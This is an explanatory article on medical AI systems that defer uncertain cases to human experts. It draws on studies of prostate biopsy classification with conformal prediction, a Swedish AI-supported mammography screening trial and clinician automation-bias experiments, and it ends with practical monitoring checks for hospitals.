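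Delay depends on when cases arrive as well as how many there are. In the model of waiting costs in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the cost of clearing a queue of *n* cases is

waiting cost per round × *n*(*n* + 1) / (2 × chance of finishing a case in a round)

With the values from the paper's main experiments, 0.03 and 35%, the penalty is 0.86 for a queue of four and 3.09 for a queue of eight, compared with 1 for an error. Doubling the queue more than triples the penalty because each case has to wait for all those ahead of it.

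A test on old records can't reveal this problem, because the expert's answers are already there and nobody has to wait for them. The hospital should therefore replay the cases, including those from the busiest days, in their original order and with realistic review times.

### Prostate biopsies

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) trained a system to detect cancer in images of prostate biopsies, then added conformal prediction with a target coverage of 99.9%. The only labels were benign and cancer, so a prediction set containing both did not narrow the diagnosis. The system flagged those biopsies for a person to review.

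| | Ordinary biopsies (794) | Atypical tissue (179) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without conformal prediction | 14 | 44 |
| Errors with conformal prediction | 1 | 3 |
| Biopsies flagged for review | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |

Assuming the remaining error was one of the original 14, conformal prediction flagged the other 13 errors on ordinary biopsies for a pathologist to correct. It also flagged 162 biopsies that the system had classified correctly, so the system alone was right on about 93% of the flagged biopsies. A pathologist who misread 2% of them, the general error rate that Olsson and colleagues cite, would leave four or five errors in total. One who misread 8% would leave about 15, slightly more than the 14 the system made alone.

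Olsson and colleagues estimated the benefit of combining the system with a pathologist by assuming expert-level accuracy on the flagged biopsies, the same kind of assumption that produced 94.8% in the earlier example. Nobody re-read the flagged biopsies in a trial.

The case for review is stronger for atypical tissue, which included rare cancers and harmless tissue that resembles cancer. The system alone would have been wrong on about 41 of the 143 flagged biopsies, or 29%, so pathologists would reduce errors unless they did as badly. But the system saved little work, because it gave a correct single label to only 33 cancers and none of the harmless biopsies.

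The study had too few calibration cases to guarantee the 99.9% target separately for each label under the standard method. That requires at least 999 cases per label, and the study had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. The method as Olsson and colleagues describe it omits the usual correction for small calibration sets, so it guarantees about 99.7% for cancers. The result of one error in 354 cancers is consistent with that.

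Conformal prediction was less successful at grading how aggressive the cancers were. With a coverage target of 80%, it gave only 37% of the cancers a single, correct grade and gave 43% a list of possible grades. The lists typically had two grades, which might still help a doctor choose a treatment. On another set of biopsies, which 23 specialists had graded independently, the lists included 83% of the specialists' grades, so some of the uncertainty reflected disagreement among experts.

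### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested a related system in routine use. The system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 instead of a prediction set, so the trial is evidence about sorting cases by difficulty, not about indeterminate predictions. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, two radiologists read every mammogram in the comparison group, while in the other group one radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the mammogram without them.

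A human read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the early results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened over the next two years.

| | With AI | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
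| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The system sent 7.2% of mammograms to two readers, and the number of readings fell by 44%. The reading time saved would be less than 44% if high-risk mammograms take longer to read.

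Screening found 29% more cancers with AI, while false alarms hardly changed. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, an indicator of missed cancers, was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's main goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't show that AI reduced these cancers.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, and the rates imply about 11 fewer cancers between screenings (82 compared with 93). Most of the rise in the share of cancers found therefore came from finding more at screening. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared only after the two years, and some might never have caused harm. Harmless cancers probably do not explain most of the difference, because Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, and 53 of the extra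 76 were invasive. Longer follow-up would make this clearer.

The trial's great advantage over the biopsy study is that it measured what radiologists did with the system. Radiologists were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of the women the system had put in this group. Hernström and colleagues showed the radiologists the scores so that they would be more alert when cancer was likely and less prone to false alarms when it was not.

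The trial tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* also reports that the trial involved one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

### Telling people that the model deferred

Most tests of deferral combine a model's predictions with answers that people gave while working alone. This method relies on people making the same decisions when they know a model has declined to answer. Two experiments suggest that knowing this changes people's decisions, but the effects differ.

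Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 deferred images each and asked whether an animal was present. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no information about the model and 61.9% when they saw only that it had deferred. The researchers suspect that people took the deferral as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long people spent.

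Showing the model's prediction reduced accuracy on average. Compared with no information, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 on those it got wrong. The experiment used equal numbers of each, but the model was actually right on 57.7% of deferred images. With that mix, showing the prediction would lower accuracy by less than one point, and it would raise accuracy if the model were right on more than about 63%. A hospital should check the model's accuracy on deferred cases before deciding to hide its predictions.

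Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, used an online survey to study how 259 clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them or none, and each condition called for a different treatment. Every clinician handled three cases alone and then six with a model. One group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table covers only decisions where the model's prediction was among those chosen to be withheld from the second group.

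| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Told that the model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The conditions that still had predictions may also have come to mind more easily.

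The cases without a model always came first, so tiredness or practice might explain some of the change. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real deferral rule wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would let some wrong predictions through.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests training might help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

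The two results are compatible. The Serengeti experiment had one question per image, so a deferral could only mean that the question was hard. The clinicians saw predictions for some conditions and a deferral for others, which made the deferred ones easier to overlook. A hospital whose model checks for several diseases should therefore test the wording of its deferrals on its own staff and count missed and unneeded treatments separately. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

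### What to watch once the system is in use

**Deferral rate.** A rise may mean that patients or equipment have changed, and it can quickly overwhelm the experts. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases a day and its specialists can review 220. If the system defers 20% of cases, they keep up, but at 25% the backlog grows by 30 cases a day. A fall can also be a bad sign, since the cascades that Mitra and colleagues tested deferred fewer images as the images got worse.

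**Changes in the inputs.** Olsson and colleagues used a standard statistical test to compare the system's predictions on new biopsies with those on the calibration biopsies. They needed 49 biopsies to detect a change of scanner, and 10 or 12 when both the laboratory and the scanner were new. A hospital can run this check before relying on new equipment. A hospital that repeats the check every week at the usual 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year if nothing changes. Gradual changes would probably take more cases to detect.

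Specialists who see only hard cases might become less accurate because they tire sooner or lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. No published study seems to have tested this directly, and the Swedish trial can't show it because its radiologists also read low-risk mammograms.

A specialist's accuracy on deferred cases can fall even if their skill hasn't changed. Suppose a specialist is right on 140 of 200 deferred cases, and a better classifier then takes over the easier half, on which the specialist was right 85 times. The specialist is now right on 55 of the remaining 100, so accuracy has fallen from 70% to 55%. To check whether skill has changed, the hospital can mix old cases with known diagnoses into the specialist's queue and compare results on those over time. Including some easy ones would also give the specialist more varied practice.

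**Mistakes on kept cases.** The system normally gets no feedback on the cases it keeps, so its accuracy on them can fall without anyone noticing. Later outcomes can reveal these mistakes, but the Swedish trial had to follow women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Sending a random sample of kept cases to an expert is faster and also reduces the bias from retraining only on deferred cases.

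If the classifier is normally right on 96% of kept cases, the hospital could review 100 of them each month and investigate if it finds eight or more errors. This would cause a false alarm in about 5% of months. If accuracy fell to 90%, each monthly review would have about a 79% chance of triggering an investigation. The reviewers should not see the classifier's answer first, because it might influence theirs.

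**The deferral threshold.** A hospital can check whether it defers too many or too few cases by comparing those just either side of the threshold. Palomba and colleagues use this method, called regression discontinuity, when the model's answers to deferred cases are unavailable. Suppose the classifier is right on 75% of the cases it barely keeps, and the specialist is right on 82% of those it barely defers. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the specialist adds about seven percentage points of accuracy at the threshold. The hospital should then defer more cases if consultations are free, but fewer if each carries a fee of 0.10, because the fee exceeds the gain of about 0.07.

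The check requires true diagnoses for cases on both sides of the threshold, often many of them. On the real data sets that Palomba and colleagues tried, most of the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the expert or the model was better at the threshold. A hospital may therefore have to combine several months of cases, and the specialists, the patients or the classifier may change during that time.
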